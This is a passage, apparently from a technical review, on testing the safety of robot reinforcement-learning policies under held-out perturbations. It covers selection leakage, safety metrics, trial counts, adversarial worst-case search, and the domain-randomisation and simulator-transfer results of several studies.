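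As and colleagues draw each of several parameters at random, so they all vary together. This tests some combinations without trying them all, and the average cost covers the whole mixture. But, as in training, random draws seldom combine several extremes, which may be where the robot is least safe. Failures are also harder to trace, because if a policy exceeds its budget in the quadruped task, the cause could be the torso, the floor, the sideways leg motors or some mixture of them.

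The soft-ground test by Cha and colleagues combined softer ground, rough terrain and feet with a different shape and mass, none of which training had included. All the policies used the same terrain and starting positions, so the comparison between training methods was fair. But here too, any of the three changes could have caused a fall.

A reasonable compromise is to test single changes first and then pairs. Five parameters form ten pairs, and ten values of each parameter give 100 combinations per pair, so testing all the pairs takes 1,000 environments. This would find the failure caused by the slippery floor and the heavy load together. It could still miss failures that occur only when three parameters change at once. Finding those would require random draws or a search for the worst case.

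### Fixed for the episode, or changing midway

In the simplest tests, the experimenter sets the parameters at the start of an episode and keeps them fixed. This suits properties such as leg length, but it works less well for friction and motor strength, because a real robot can step from carpet onto tiles and its battery voltage can drop.

The difference matters most for policies with memory. The controller that Cha and colleagues trained includes a recurrent network, which condenses past observations into 24 numbers that the policy uses alongside its current measurements. Such memory can help a robot adjust its gait to the floor it is on. But if the floor never changes, the test measures only how well the robot adjusts once, from a standing start.

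Suppose a robot needs 50 steps to adjust to a new floor and is unsafe mostly during those steps. In a 1,000-step episode on a single floor, it spends 5 per cent of its time adjusting. If the floor changes every 100 steps, it spends half its time adjusting and could be unsafe ten times as often, even if both tests use the same floors.

A change during an episode can be a held-out perturbation even if every value is inside the training range. Haridevan and colleagues drew new parameters only once every ten training episodes, so their drone's mass never changed in flight during training. If a drone trained this way dropped a parcel, its mass could be within the training range before and after the drop, but the policy would have had no training on the change itself.

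Experimenters who include such changes also have to choose when they occur. A floor that becomes slippery while a foot is in the air poses a different problem from one that becomes slippery while the foot is bearing weight. If the change always comes at the same time step, the result may depend on where the robot is in its stride. Drawing the time at random avoids this. Sudden and gradual changes also need separate tests, since a robot may cope with a battery that drains over ten minutes but fall when the voltage drops suddenly.

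Episodes have to be long enough for late failures to occur. In the 60-second soft-ground test, Cha and colleagues ran three policies trained with random forces on the robot's joints. One fell after 12 seconds and another after 52. In a 20-second episode, the length they used for the widened ranges, the policy that fell at 52 seconds would have counted as a success.

### Keeping the test out of the tuning

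Even a well-chosen perturbation loses its value as a test if developers use it to improve the policy. Selection leakage happens when developers use test results to make design choices and then report results from the same test. For example, they might choose the width of a training range, the strength of a safety penalty, or which trained policy to keep. The policy never trains in the test environments, but information about them still reaches it through these choices.

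Part of the problem is that the policy with the lowest measured cost may just have been lucky. Suppose a developer trains 20 policies that all have a true average cost of 27 in the test environment, above the budget of 25. If each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 2, the lowest of the 20 measurements will be about 23.3 on average, so the developer would typically pick a policy that appears to meet the budget but actually exceeds it. Running that policy again in new episodes would expose the mistake.

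The chosen settings may also suit only the perturbations in the test, and running new episodes doesn't fix this. Suppose a developer tries several penalty strengths on a floor with a friction of 0.3 and keeps the weakest one that holds the policy's cost within the budget. The policy will probably keep passing on that floor in new episodes. But the penalty is only just strong enough, so a heavier load or a softer floor could push the cost over the budget.

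A perturbation is no longer held out once the training range includes it. This may happen most often when a policy fails on a floor at 0.3 and its developers extend the training range down to 0.25, then run the test again. Extending the range is a sensible way to improve the robot, but the developers then need a new held-out perturbation to test how the policy extrapolates.

Queeney and Benosman appear to have used their perturbed test environments to choose a training setting. During training, their method alters the robot's predicted movements by random percentages, and the setting, ε, controls the average size of these alterations. They compared four values of ε on two of their tasks, Walker Run and Quadruped Run, and chose 0.10 because it gave strong safety without much loss of reward. Both tasks also count towards their final results.

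The effect is probably small, since they chose one number from four candidates and used it for every task. But the walker and the quadruped account for four of the five tasks, so the cart-and-pole task provides the cleanest evidence. They chose the strictness of each safety constraint more carefully, by comparing the rewards that two standard algorithms earned during training. They did not use the perturbed environments to make that choice.

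Leakage can also involve a real robot. In the method of As and colleagues, a larger penalty weight makes the policy more cautious. They advise starting on the real system with the largest weight in a plausible range, then reducing it until the measured cost is close to the budget. They say the first deployment is already safe if the initial weight is large enough, and that the later trials serve only to improve performance.

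Only that first deployment tests zero-shot safety, because nobody has yet used the robot to choose anything. By the end of the procedure, the developers have selected a weight that brings this robot close to its limit, so it stays within the budget partly because of that selection. That weight also leaves little margin for a second robot with worn joints or a weaker battery.

Machine-learning researchers normally deal with leakage by dividing their data into training, validation and test sets. They choose settings using the validation set and don't use the test set until those choices are final. With held-out perturbations, the sets have to contain different kinds of perturbation as well as different episodes. If validation and testing both use slippery floors, the final test can reveal settings that did well in validation by luck, but not settings that suit only slippery floors.

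A developer might train with varied masses and motor strengths, tune the penalty on slippery floors and heavy payloads, and save longer delays and soft ground for the final test. The tuned policy may then fail on soft ground because nothing in the validation set resembled it. Such a failure is useful to know about because the real robot may also meet conditions that nobody used for tuning.

The result of such a test depends on which perturbations are used for tuning and which are held out. If training takes little compute, developers can swap the two sets and repeat the process, tuning from scratch each time. They can't reuse settings from an earlier round, because those settings were tuned on perturbations that are now in the test set.

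Published benchmarks make this separation harder to maintain. Several of the tests used by As and colleagues are based on Queeney and Benosman's approach, and anyone developing a new method can read both papers' test ranges in advance. Developers may favour ideas that suit longer poles and denser torsos, even if they never tune a number on those tests. An outside group could prevent this by choosing the final perturbations and revealing them only after the developers have handed over a finished policy.

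## How should safety be scored, and how many trials are enough?

A test with held-out perturbations can produce thousands of episode costs, which are usually scored by comparing their mean with the budget. The mean can hide dangerous environments, just as it can in training. Suppose a quadruped with a budget of 25 unsafe steps per episode averages 10 in 90 per cent of the test environments and 120 in the other 10 per cent. Its mean cost is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 120 = 21, so it passes, although it averages almost five times its budget in one environment in ten.

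### Measures of safety

As and colleagues judge policies mainly by mean cost, which the budget limits. Queeney and Benosman also report the percentage of policies that stay within budget across all tasks and test environments. For a single policy, the equivalent measure is the share of environments in which it exceeds the budget, which is 10 per cent for the quadruped.

Small and large overruns count equally towards that share. A tail average also reflects their size. The best known is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the mean cost over a chosen fraction of the worst cases. Over the worst 10 per cent of environments, the quadruped's CVaR is 120. Over the worst 20 per cent it is 65, because half of those environments have a cost of only 10.

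The table compares the quadruped's policy, A, with two invented policies that cost the same everywhere.

| Measure | A: 10 or 120 | B: always 24 | C: always 26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean cost | 21 | 24 | 26 |
| Environments over budget | 10% | 0% | 100% |
| Mean of the worst 10% | 120 | 24 | 26 |
| Worst case | 120 | 24 | 26 |

Policy A has the best mean and the worst tail. Policy C exceeds the budget everywhere, but only by one step, and most engineers would probably prefer it to A.

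In published results, too, different measures can favour different methods. Queeney and Benosman tested a version of their method that averages over possible dynamics. Its mean cost was 0.67 times that of ordinary safe training, compared with 0.72 for domain randomisation on the tested parameter, but it stayed within budget slightly less often, in 74 per cent of cases against 76. Cost ratios also don't show whether a policy is within budget. Halving a cost of 300 leaves 150, still above the 100 unsafe steps that Queeney and Benosman allow in a 1,000-step episode.

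The worst case in a random sample of environments depends on the sample's size, even though it seems the most cautious measure. A sample of ten has a 35 per cent chance (0.9¹⁰) of missing the environments that are dangerous for policy A, while a sample of a thousand would almost certainly include some. Two laboratories can therefore compare their worst cases only if they ran similar numbers of environments.

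Falls need a separate count. A fall can do more damage than many steps with a joint near its limit, and the joint cost may not register it. If the simulator ends the episode when the robot falls, a robot that falls at step 20 can't exceed a budget of 25 unsafe steps. Experimenters can avoid this by reporting the share of episodes that contain a fall (the fall rate) or by adding a cost for every step left in the episode after the fall.

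As and colleagues also report cost underestimation, which shows whether a policy's cost was lower in the training simulations than in the test. It doesn't show whether the policy is safe, since a policy with a cost of 60 in both training and the test has no underestimation but is unsafe in both.

### Training runs, environments and episodes

A measured cost depends partly on chance, for three reasons. First, training starts from random network weights and uses random exploration, so a different random seed (the number that starts the program's random number generator) produces a different policy. Second, the experimenter draws the test environments at random. Third, the same policy performs better in some episodes than in others, even in one environment, because its starting position and sensor noise vary.

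Running more episodes averages out only the variation between episodes. If every policy runs in every environment, and the three effects simply add, the standard error of the mean cost is

√(σ²(seed)/S + σ²(env)/E + σ²(ep)/N),

where S is the number of trained policies, E the number of environments and N the total number of episodes. Each σ is the standard deviation from one source. Let these be 8 unsafe steps between seeds, 10 between environments and 15 between episodes. One policy run 20 times in each of 50 environments gives a standard error of 8.1. Ten policies run twice in each of the same environments also take 1,000 episodes, but the standard error is 2.9. With a single policy it can never go below 8, even after a million episodes.

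A manufacturer who plans to deploy one policy can test that policy thoroughly and ignore others trained by the same method. But the result doesn't show that the method will produce another safe policy when the manufacturer retrains for next year's robot.

*From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026) reports that, on a real, low-cost robot arm, four training seeds with 200 demonstrations each produced policies that failed to start moving in 8, 7, 4 and 0 of their 10 episodes. If all four policies had the same chance of failing to start, a result this uneven would occur about once in a thousand experiments. Someone who had trained only the last policy could have run many more episodes without learning that the method often produces policies that fail to start.

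*CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for reinforcement learning with safety constraints, trained 20 seeds on each of eight tasks. Averaged over tasks, the confidence interval narrowed from about 90 per cent with two seeds to 40 per cent with three and 22 per cent with five. Adding more seeds helped little on most tasks. A small sample can also make results look more precise than they are. On two tasks, the first three runs happened to agree, so the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20. Queeney and Benosman, like As and colleagues, use five seeds, which is reasonable by this standard but may be too few to separate similar methods on a difficult task.

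Many researchers don't report this variation. In a review of deep reinforcement learning for cybersecurity, *SoK* (2026) found no discussion of multiple training runs in 38 of 66 papers. *WATERFALL* (2026), on automated reward design, uses five or ten seeds per reward design and usually 1,000 episodes per seed. With 1,000 episodes, the standard error of one policy's success rate is at most 1.6 percentage points, and comparing seeds shows how much the policies differ.

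The number of environments can limit a result in the same way. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of robot hands, points out that when researchers claim success on unseen objects, what matters is how many objects they tried. Similarly, if a policy is tested for three hundred episodes on three floors, the sample size for a claim about new floors is three.

For a fixed number of episodes with one policy, drawing a new environment for every episode gives the most precise estimate of mean cost. Estimating the share of environments over budget requires repeated episodes in each environment, because each one needs its own mean. Suppose every environment has a true mean cost of 20, below the budget of 25, and episode costs have a standard deviation of 15. With 10 episodes each, about 15 per cent of the environments will appear to be over budget by chance. With 100 episodes each,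 almost none will. Queeney and Benosman evaluate their policies with 10 episodes, so their percentages probably contain some errors of this kind, in both directions.

### What a clean record proves

A policy that never falls in testing may still fall occasionally. If its probability of falling in an episode is p, the probability of n independent episodes without a fall is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that leaves at least a 5 per cent chance of such a clean record solves

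(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

If a policy completes n episodes without a fall, the 95 per cent upper bound on its fall rate, p, is about 3/n when p is small, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 episodes without a fall, the bound is about 1 per cent, and lowering it to 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 such episodes. One fall in 300 episodes raises the bound from 1 to about 1.6 per cent.

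Evaluations of robot manipulation often consist of only 10 to 60 trials, according to Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026) in *Beyond Binary Success*. If 60 trials produce no events, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 5 per cent on the event rate. The rule becomes inaccurate for ten trials, where the Wilson interval, used in *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026), is more suitable. With no events in ten trials, that interval extends to 28 per cent.

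Whether a 1 per cent fall rate is low enough depends on how often the robot works. At that rate, a robot that completes 100 episodes a day would fall about once a day. Even at 0.1 per cent, it would fall about every ten days. Three thousand episodes are easy to run in a fast simulator, but on hardware they could take weeks and wear out the robot, so the conditions might change during the test.

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent, but *Physical AI* warns that robot trials may be correlated through a shared set-up, a shared operator or continuous operation. In *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a benchmark in which a simulated robot does one job after another without a reset, a badly placed part can spoil several later jobs. Thirty runs of ten jobs therefore provide less information than 300 independent trials. The benchmark advises treating the whole run as the statistical unit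 or allowing for the dependence between jobs.

The bound also applies only to the distribution of conditions that the experimenter sampled. Suppose 1 per cent of test episodes take place on very slippery floors, and the robot falls in half of those episodes and in no others. Its overall fall rate is 0.5 per cent, and it has a 22 per cent chance of completing 300 episodes without a fall. If it did so, the experimenter could correctly report an upper bound of 1 per cent for the test distribution, but the same robot would fall in half of its episodes in a kitchen where the floor is always that slippery.

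### How many trials to compare two policies

Comparing two training methods can take more trials than expected. *Physical AI* gives about 356 independent trials per policy as the number needed to distinguish a success rate of 60 per cent from one of 70 per cent. This allows a 5 per cent chance of declaring a difference that doesn't exist and a 20 per cent chance of missing the real one. The same calculation for fall rates of 1 and 2 per cent gives about 2,300 trials per policy, even though the less safe policy falls twice as often.

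*RoboLab* (2026), a simulation benchmark, recommends at least 100 episodes per task for conclusions about a single task. With ten episodes, the 95 per cent confidence interval around a success rate near 50 per cent extends about 30 percentage points either way, while with 100 it extends about 10. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* describes a stricter practice at the Toyota Research Institute, which runs 50 trials on hardware and 200 in simulation for each task, policy and condition. The policies run in random order, and the evaluators don't know which one is running. The survey notes that the institute chose those numbers of trials without deriving them.

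Experimenters can save trials by stopping once the answer is clear, but they can't simply check an ordinary significance test after every trial. Repeated checks give chance more opportunities to produce a convincing difference. Snyder and colleagues use a test that remains valid under continual checking. It begins with an evidence score of 1 and, after each pair of trials, multiplies the score by

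1 + ξ(r₁ − r₀).

Here r₁ and r₀ are the new and old policies' results, on a scale from 0 to 1. The number ξ, also between 0 and 1, works like the size of a bet, and the test sets it before the next results arrive. If the new policy is no better, the score is not expected to grow, and its chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 5 per cent. The experimenter can therefore stop when the score reaches 20 and declare the new policy better.

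In validation data from more than 4,500 hardware trials and 2,000 simulated ones, the method needed up to 70 per cent fewer trials than standard fixed-size tests. It also separated policies faster with graded results than with success or failure alone. Safety costs are graded, so they should suit the method, with each policy's result set to 1 minus its fraction of unsafe steps. Small differences would still take many trials to detect. If one policy has 20 fewer unsafe steps per 1,000, the score grows by at most about 2 per cent per pair, so reaching a score of 20 takes roughly 150 pairs.

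### Searching for the worst case

Random sampling uses most of its trials on conditions that the robot handles easily, so an experimenter may prefer to search for failures directly. The simplest search runs the policy in a batch of environments, keeps those with the highest cost, varies them slightly and repeats. This favours unlucky episodes as well as dangerous environments, so the experimenter should rerun the final environment before recording its cost. *ROBOGATE* (2026) instead concentrates its trials along the whole boundary between success and failure, so that engineers can see which combinations of conditions are dangerous.

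Disturbances that change during an episode are harder to search because there are so many possible sequences. To search them, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, trained a second neural network to attack the walking policy of ANYmal, a quadruped robot. At every control step, the attacker receives the robot's measurements and chooses a disturbance. It receives a penalty for each step on which the robot hasn't failed, and rewards for tilting the body, shaking it or driving the motors past their torque limits. These rewards give the attacker a training signal before it has caused its first fall.

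When Shi and colleagues rewarded the attacker only for lowering the walking policy's own reward, the attacker learned to make the robot track its commanded speed badly but never made it fall. A search for unsafe behaviour therefore needs a measure of safety as its goal.

They first attacked a simple policy walking over flat ground at 0.4 metres per second, with pushes of up to 100 newtons along each horizontal axis. Four standard tests with random pushes produced no falls in 1,000 trials, while the learned attacker made the robot fall every time. These results are compatible because the random trials only limit the fall rate under random pushes, to about 0.3 per cent by the rule of three, and not the rate under pushes timed to cause a fall.

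The comparison was somewhat unequal because the attacker could change its force at every control step, while the random forces changed at most once every two seconds. But a contest with human attackers suggests that this difference wasn't the whole explanation. Shi and colleagues gave 100 volunteers with a background in robotics five minutes each to topple the same simulated robot by pushing it and overriding some of its commands. Three succeeded, with average times to topple it ranging from 4.0 to 11.5 seconds. An automated attacker that could make only five changes per second and had no access to joint measurements needed 1.38 seconds.

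The team then attacked a much more robust policy from the winners of DARPA's underground robotics competition. The attacker could falsify the robot's estimate of its orientation by up to 3 degrees, alter its speed commands by up to 0.5 metres per second and apply forces of up to 15 newtons to its feet. None of these attacks toppled the robot alone, but any two together did, so testing one kind of disturbance at a time would have missed these failures.

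### Could the worst cases really happen?

A search can find failures that would never occur in use. Shi and colleagues note that applying a 10,000-newton force to a 50-kilogram robot would reveal nothing useful about its controller. They based their limits on field experience and allowed each disturbance to change by at most a tenth of its maximum every 0.02 seconds. They also penalised attackers whose output changed abruptly. Motion-capture measurements support the 3-degree limit, because the error in the robot's own orientation estimate peaked at almost that much, even on flat indoor ground.

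They also carried out the attack on a real ANYmal, using only false orientation readings and altered commands because they couldn't reproduce the simulated forces accurately. The robot lost its balance in both simulation and reality with errors of up to 3 degrees, but stayed up in both with errors of up to 2 degrees. The team stopped the real robot before it hit the ground. These matching results are good evidence that the weakness wasn't an artefact of the simulator.

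A fall under attack is weaker evidence that the robot would fall in ordinary use. Every individual error was realistic, but the attacker could watch the robot's posture, hold an error at its peak and change the commands at the worst moment, whereas sensor noise isn't chosen to make the robot fall. Shi and colleagues call the risk of meeting such failures in operation "non-negligible", but they don't measure how often a harmful sequence would arise without an attacker.

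The objection is weaker when the perturbation is fixed before the episode starts, because it can't then change in response to what the robot does. *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) searched for slight changes to an object's shape that made simulated robots fail to grasp or insert it, and confirmed failures on real robots. An engineer can judge whether those cases matter by asking only whether the robot will encounter objects with similar shapes.

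Even an unlikely attack can provide a useful safety margin. Shi and colleagues reduced the size of the disturbances until the robot survived, and engineers can compare that size with the errors they expect in service. But a poor attacker may miss a smaller disturbance that would also make the robot fail, so the measured margin may be too large. Shi and colleagues do not guarantee that their search finds every weakness. Each of their training runs tended to settle on one strategy, and they changed the attacker's rewards to find self-collisions and overloaded motors as well as falls.

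If the experimenter knows how likely each test condition is, importance sampling can estimate the failure rate from a targeted search. It tests dangerous conditions more often than they occur, then compensates by weighting each result by the condition's probability in the target distribution divided by its probability in the targeted sample. He, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*, train a network to predict which conditions are risky and choose those more often.

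For example, suppose very slippery floors make up 0.1 per cent of the test distribution, but an experimenter uses them for 500 of 1,000 episodes. If the robot falls in 100 of those 500, its fall rate on these floors is 20 per cent, so they contribute 0.001 × 0.2 = 0.0002, or 0.02 percentage points, to the overall fall rate. Ordinary random sampling would need about 5,000 episodes on average to produce one such fall.

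The other 500 episodes are still needed because the search may have missed another danger. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) likewise mixes targeted sampling with a broader distribution, which prevents any one trial from having an extreme weight. Even if those 500 episodes contain no falls, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.6 per cent for the fall rate on ordinary floors, which is 30 times the contribution from slippery floors.

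## How do domain-randomised policies fare in these tests?

On the six simulated tasks built by As and colleagues, policies trained with ordinary domain randomisation exceeded their safety budget every time. In tests by other laboratories, some domain-randomised robots kept their balance far outside their training range, while others fell almost at once. In one test, switching to another simulator increased the robot's errors more than the perturbation did.

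### Over budget on six tasks out of six

As and colleagues trained two standard kinds of policy on each task, with five random seeds for each. One kind trained only in the nominal environment, and the other trained with domain randomisation that kept the parameters held out for the test fixed. In the test environments, both kinds had an average cost above the budget on all six tasks.

As and colleagues propose a more cautious training method in the same paper, and it stayed within budget on all six tasks, so the perturbations had not made safe behaviour impossible. The choice of training algorithm doesn't seem to explain the failures either. On a separate task, balancing a pole on a cart, they used a different reinforcement learning algorithm and a different way of enforcing the budget, and domain randomisation again exceeded the budget.

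One of the methods used to enforce the budget illustrates why these policies stay so close to it. Before each update, the program estimates the policy's safety cost. If the estimate is above the budget, the update reduces cost. Otherwise, it increases reward and ignores cost. A policy well within its budget therefore keeps receiving reward-only updates until its cost is back near the limit.

As and colleagues also found that domain randomisation underestimated the cost on all six tasks, and by more than their cautious method did. Costs rose when the policies moved to the test environments, so unfinished training alone does not explain the overruns.

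Lemma 4.1 allows costs to fall as well as rise. They probably rose partly because some of the perturbations only make the task harder. The quadruped's floor, for instance, only becomes more slippery. Average cost can also rise when a parameter moves both ways, because the cost of a policy tuned to the middle may rise more in one direction than it falls in the other. If a longer pole adds 20 unsafe steps and a shorter one removes 5, the average goes up by 7.5.

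The benchmark used by As and colleagues is a poor guide to how often domain randomisation fails on robot tasks in general. Domain randomisation failed on all six tasks, but As and colleagues chose the test ranges and were presenting a competing method. For five of the tasks they followed the approach of Queeney and Benosman, who were also proposing an alternative to domain randomisation. These circumstances can bias a benchmark even if everyone acts in good faith. A task on which ordinary domain randomisation is already safe can't be used to show that a new method is safer, so researchers have little reason to include it.

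The domain-randomised walker trained with varied motor strength, and the test then changed the length of its torso. Its failure shows that varying motor strength in training did not prepare it for changes in torso length. By contrast, domain randomisation stayed within budget in 76 per cent of Queeney and Benosman's cases when training varied the same parameter as the test.

### Falls and near misses in other laboratories

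A two-legged robot called TRON 1 failed badly in one such test. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Domain Randomization*, trained walking policies for this 19 kg robot, which has point-like feet. In training, the payload varied from −1 to 3 kg (a negative payload makes the body lighter) and friction from 0.4 to 1.2. They moved the policies to a second simulator, MuJoCo, and tested them with a 15 kg payload and, separately, on a floor with a friction of 0.25. Each test lasted 1,000 seconds, with a new speed command every 10 seconds. The score was the share of these 100 segments that the robot completed without failing.

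Over three training seeds, the robot completed about 3 per cent of the segments with the payload and 54 per cent on the slippery floor. With the payload, it collapsed backwards soon after starting. A policy that Dai and colleagues had adapted to the payload carried it with slightly less torque overall and completed 97 per cent of its segments, so the motors were strong enough. Dai and colleagues attributed the collapse to a lack of torque, but the domain-randomised policy had presumably never learned a posture in which the robot could hold up so much weight.

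The payload was five times the heaviest used in training, while the friction was only slightly below the lowest. Both tests also changed the simulator, which may account for some of the failures. A run in MuJoCo with payload and friction within the training range would show how many.

*SKooP* (2026) reports a better outcome for Cyberdog 2, a quadruped that had to balance on its hind legs. Its training combined domain randomisation with a network that has the robot's left-right symmetry built in and a learned prediction of its movements. Friction in training ranged from 1.0 to 3.0, but the robot didn't fail in MuJoCo at 0.4. It also didn't fail when pushes changed its speed by 0.3 metres per second, compared with at most 0.2 in training.

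A test can be far outside the training range and still be fairly easy. Relative to the width of the training range, Cyberdog's test was further outside than the one that made TRON 1 slip. But a floor with a friction coefficient of 0.4 is much easier than one at 0.25, and TRON 1 had trained at 0.4. Cyberdog was also commanded to stay in one place, so it probably needed less grip than a walking robot.

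Domain randomisation may also have helped a robot walk on feet of unfamiliar shapes. In *Around the World*, Flores Alvarez, Lintu and Hong (2026) trained MiNI-Q, a 270-gram quadruped, in simulation with one spherical foot and three cylindrical ones. They then fitted the real robot with hexagonal, square and spiked feet and ran it three times with each shape on each of four surfaces. It walked in every combination, without retraining or any signal to identify its feet.

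The robot followed its commanded speed less accurately with the new feet. At a commanded 0.15 metres per second, the error was 0.04 to 0.07 metres per second with rounded feet and 0.055 to 0.136 with the new shapes. The largest error, about nine-tenths of the commanded speed, came from the spiked feet on turf, where the tips caught on the fibres. Flores Alvarez and colleagues note that measuring how much the randomisation helped would require testing a robot trained only on rounded feet. A light robot moving slowly over flat surfaces might have managed without randomisation.

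These three teams counted falls and measured how closely the robot followed its commands, but none of them set a safety budget. Their successes don't contradict the overruns that As and colleagues found, because a robot can stay on its feet for a whole episode while repeatedly swinging its joints too close to their limits.

### Ice on a racetrack

A driving study tested more directly whether training exposure matters. In *Dynamics Distillation for Efficient and Transferable Control Learning*, Gu, Chitta and colleagues (2026) used two simulators. BeamNG.tech models the car as a deformable body and represents tyre grip in detail, but it ran only about two training steps per second. GPUDrive can run hundreds of scenes in parallel, but it normally moves its cars by simplified rules that leave out much of the physics.

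To combine the two, they recorded eight hours of human driving in BeamNG, half on asphalt and half on a mixture of asphalt and ice. They trained models on these recordings to predict the car's next movement from its recent movements and the driver's commands. These models replaced the simplified rules in GPUDrive, where the policies trained at about 6,000 steps per second. Finally, they tested the policies in BeamNG with no further training.

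The policies had to steer, accelerate and brake to follow a planned path. Some trained only on asphalt. Others trained on a surface that switched at random between asphalt and ice partway through an episode, which amounts to domain randomisation over two surfaces. Ice was therefore a held-out perturbation only for the policies trained on asphalt alone.

The test track was a simulated version of Putnam Park, a 2.765 km racing circuit, and the planned path came from the fastest recorded lap. Every policy completed the circuit on dry asphalt. Gu and colleagues then added seven patches of ice and measured how far the car travelled before it spun out. The table gives the average distance over ten runs as a share of the lap. The "physics-based" models use equations for the tyres and drivetrain. The transformer is a neural network that learned entirely from the recordings.

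| Model used in training | Surfaces in training | Distance before losing control |
|---|---|---|
| Physics-based | Asphalt | 29.6% |
| Physics-based with learned correction | Asphalt | 40.4% |
| Physics-based with learned correction | Asphalt and ice | 83.4% |
| Transformer | Asphalt | 19.0% |
| Transformer | Asphalt and ice | 58.7% |

Training on ice doubled the distance with the corrected physics-based model, from about 1.1 to 2.3 km, and tripled it with the transformer. Individual runs varied widely, but each difference is about five times its standard error, so luck in the ten runs is unlikely to explain it. The reported spread covers only repeated runs, however, and retraining with another seed might change the distances.

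On average, even the best policy lost control before finishing a lap, although its training range included ice. It had trained on an imperfect learned approximation of ice.

Choosing a policy by its results in GPUDrive, the training simulator, would have meant picking the one that spun out sooner in BeamNG. Gu and colleagues tested the policies there on turns that became icy after three seconds. With the corrected physics-based model, training on ice raised the success rate only from 18 to 19.5 per cent. The transformer policies succeeded more often, at 27.5 per cent without ice in training and 39 per cent with it. On the BeamNG track, however, the physics-based policies went further, with or without ice in training. Street corners and a racing circuit are different tasks, which may explain part of the reversal.

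Training on ice also helped much less when the policy received a label for the surface under the car. With the corrected physics-based model, adding the label cut the distance from 83.4 to 28.8 per cent, less than the same model achieved without any ice in training. Gu and colleagues suggest that the labelled policy relied on the learned model's version of ice, which didn't match the ice in BeamNG. Without a label, the policy had to react to sideways slipping and rotation, which it could measure in either simulator. For the transformer, the label reduced the distance only from 58.7 to 53.5 per cent, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

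### Changing the physics engine

Many robotics teams now run a policy in a second physics engine before they put it on a robot. The physics engine is the part of a simulator that calculates forces, contacts and movement. NVIDIA's *Domain Randomization & Sim2Sim*, a guide to its robot-training software, advises users to test in MuJoCo after training in one of the company's Isaac simulators, which use the PhysX engine.

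The second simulator is sometimes more faithful than the first. The robot in *Too Much of a Good Thing* (2026) has linkages that form closed loops, so several parts have to move together. Its developers trained new behaviours in Isaac Lab, then validated them in a MuJoCo model that represents the complete linkages. They had already checked this model against the hardware.

The same robot can behave differently in two physics engines. *A Framework for Deploying Learning-based Quadruped Loco-Manipulation* (2025) tests a quadruped with an arm on its back in Isaac Gym and MuJoCo. The body kept twisting from side to side in Isaac Gym but moved more smoothly in MuJoCo. However, the feet slid slowly across the floor in MuJoCo even when the robot was standing still, because MuJoCo treats contacts as slightly soft. With the arm held low, one of the two velocity errors was 0.231 in Isaac Gym and 0.123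 in MuJoCo.

The developers could reduce the sliding by changing a MuJoCo setting that makes friction resist slipping more firmly. Most of the velocity errors fell too, but the paper attributes this to unrealistic grip rather than a more robust policy. Tuning the second simulator until the robot walks well can therefore spoil the test.

Friction causes a less visible problem, because engines differ in how they combine the coefficients of the foot and the floor. According to NVIDIA, its Isaac simulators take the average, while MuJoCo takes the larger. In the guide's humanoid settings, the robot's static friction varies from 0.3 to 1.6 and the floor's default is 1.0. Averaging gives an effective range of 0.65 to 1.3, but copying the same numbers into MuJoCo would give 1.0 to 1.6. The test would then include none of the contacts with friction below 1.0 that were in training, and the policy would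 look more robust than it was.

NVIDIA's software avoids this by calculating the intended combined value, assigning it to one surface and setting the other to 0.01, so that the larger coefficient is always the right one. But it can't yet transfer robots with ball joints, because the engines represent those joints differently.

A robot can also behave differently in a new simulator when a motor parameter keeps its training value. One such parameter is rotor inertia, which measures how strongly a motor's spinning rotor resists changes in speed. Isaac Gym sets it to zero by default, but *SKooP* reports that a value of zero in MuJoCo made the robot fail. The robot worked at 0.002 and 0.005 kg m², even though training had never included either value. Zero probably caused trouble because very light joints accelerate so sharply that they can be hard to simulate.

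The Cyberdog measurements also separate the effect of the engine from that of the floor. The table shows the mean squared error in the robot's turning speed.

| Friction | Isaac Gym | MuJoCo |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, the lowest in training | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| 0.4, outside the range | 0.28 | 0.60 |

The error rose from 0.17 in training to 0.60 in the final test. Changing the engine added about 0.33, roughly three-quarters of the increase, while lowering the friction added only about 0.1. The friction figure is uncertain because two Isaac Gym measurements under apparently identical settings differ by 0.06. The robot's error in linear speed, though, was slightly lower in MuJoCo.

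Real motors can differ from simulated ones by even more. Flores Alvarez and colleagues moved one of MiNI-Q's legs through test movements and compared the motion with a simulation based on the motors' nominal settings. The simulated joints were off by about 28 degrees. After the team fitted the stiffness, damping, friction and rotor inertia to the measurements, the error fell below 2 degrees. In *Isaac Sim-to-Real* (2026), a policy for the Unitree Go1 quadruped trained with randomised friction and mass, among other things, transferred poorly until its developers added a neural network that imitates the real motors.

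### When a porting error looks like poor generalisation

Moving a policy between simulators means rewriting the code that prepares its inputs and carries out its commands. If the new code lists the legs in a different order from the original or reverses the sign of an angle, the robot will fall over even if the policy is good. This looks like a failure to generalise, and a slippery floor in the same test may make that explanation more convincing.

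Flores Alvarez and colleagues checked for such errors separately. They fed the same recorded joint angles and body movements into the input code for each simulator and confirmed that the results agreed to the limit of the computer's precision. This comparison involves no physics, so any disagreement must come from the code. They also replayed a recorded run in three simulators, using the same policy and motor parameters.

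Testing across engines exposed a fault in Isaac Gym that occurred when the simulated motors received torque commands, but not when they received target positions. MiNI-Q's lower legs weigh about a gram each, so even a small torque can change their speed a great deal in a few thousandths of a second. Isaac Gym advanced in 2-millisecond steps and held each torque constant while it made several passes at the contact calculation. MuJoCo, which used 1-millisecond steps and handled torque differently, didn't show the fault. The team switched training to position commands, which the real motors use anyway. Without the comparison, they might have concluded that the policy couldn't cope with the real robot's dynamics.

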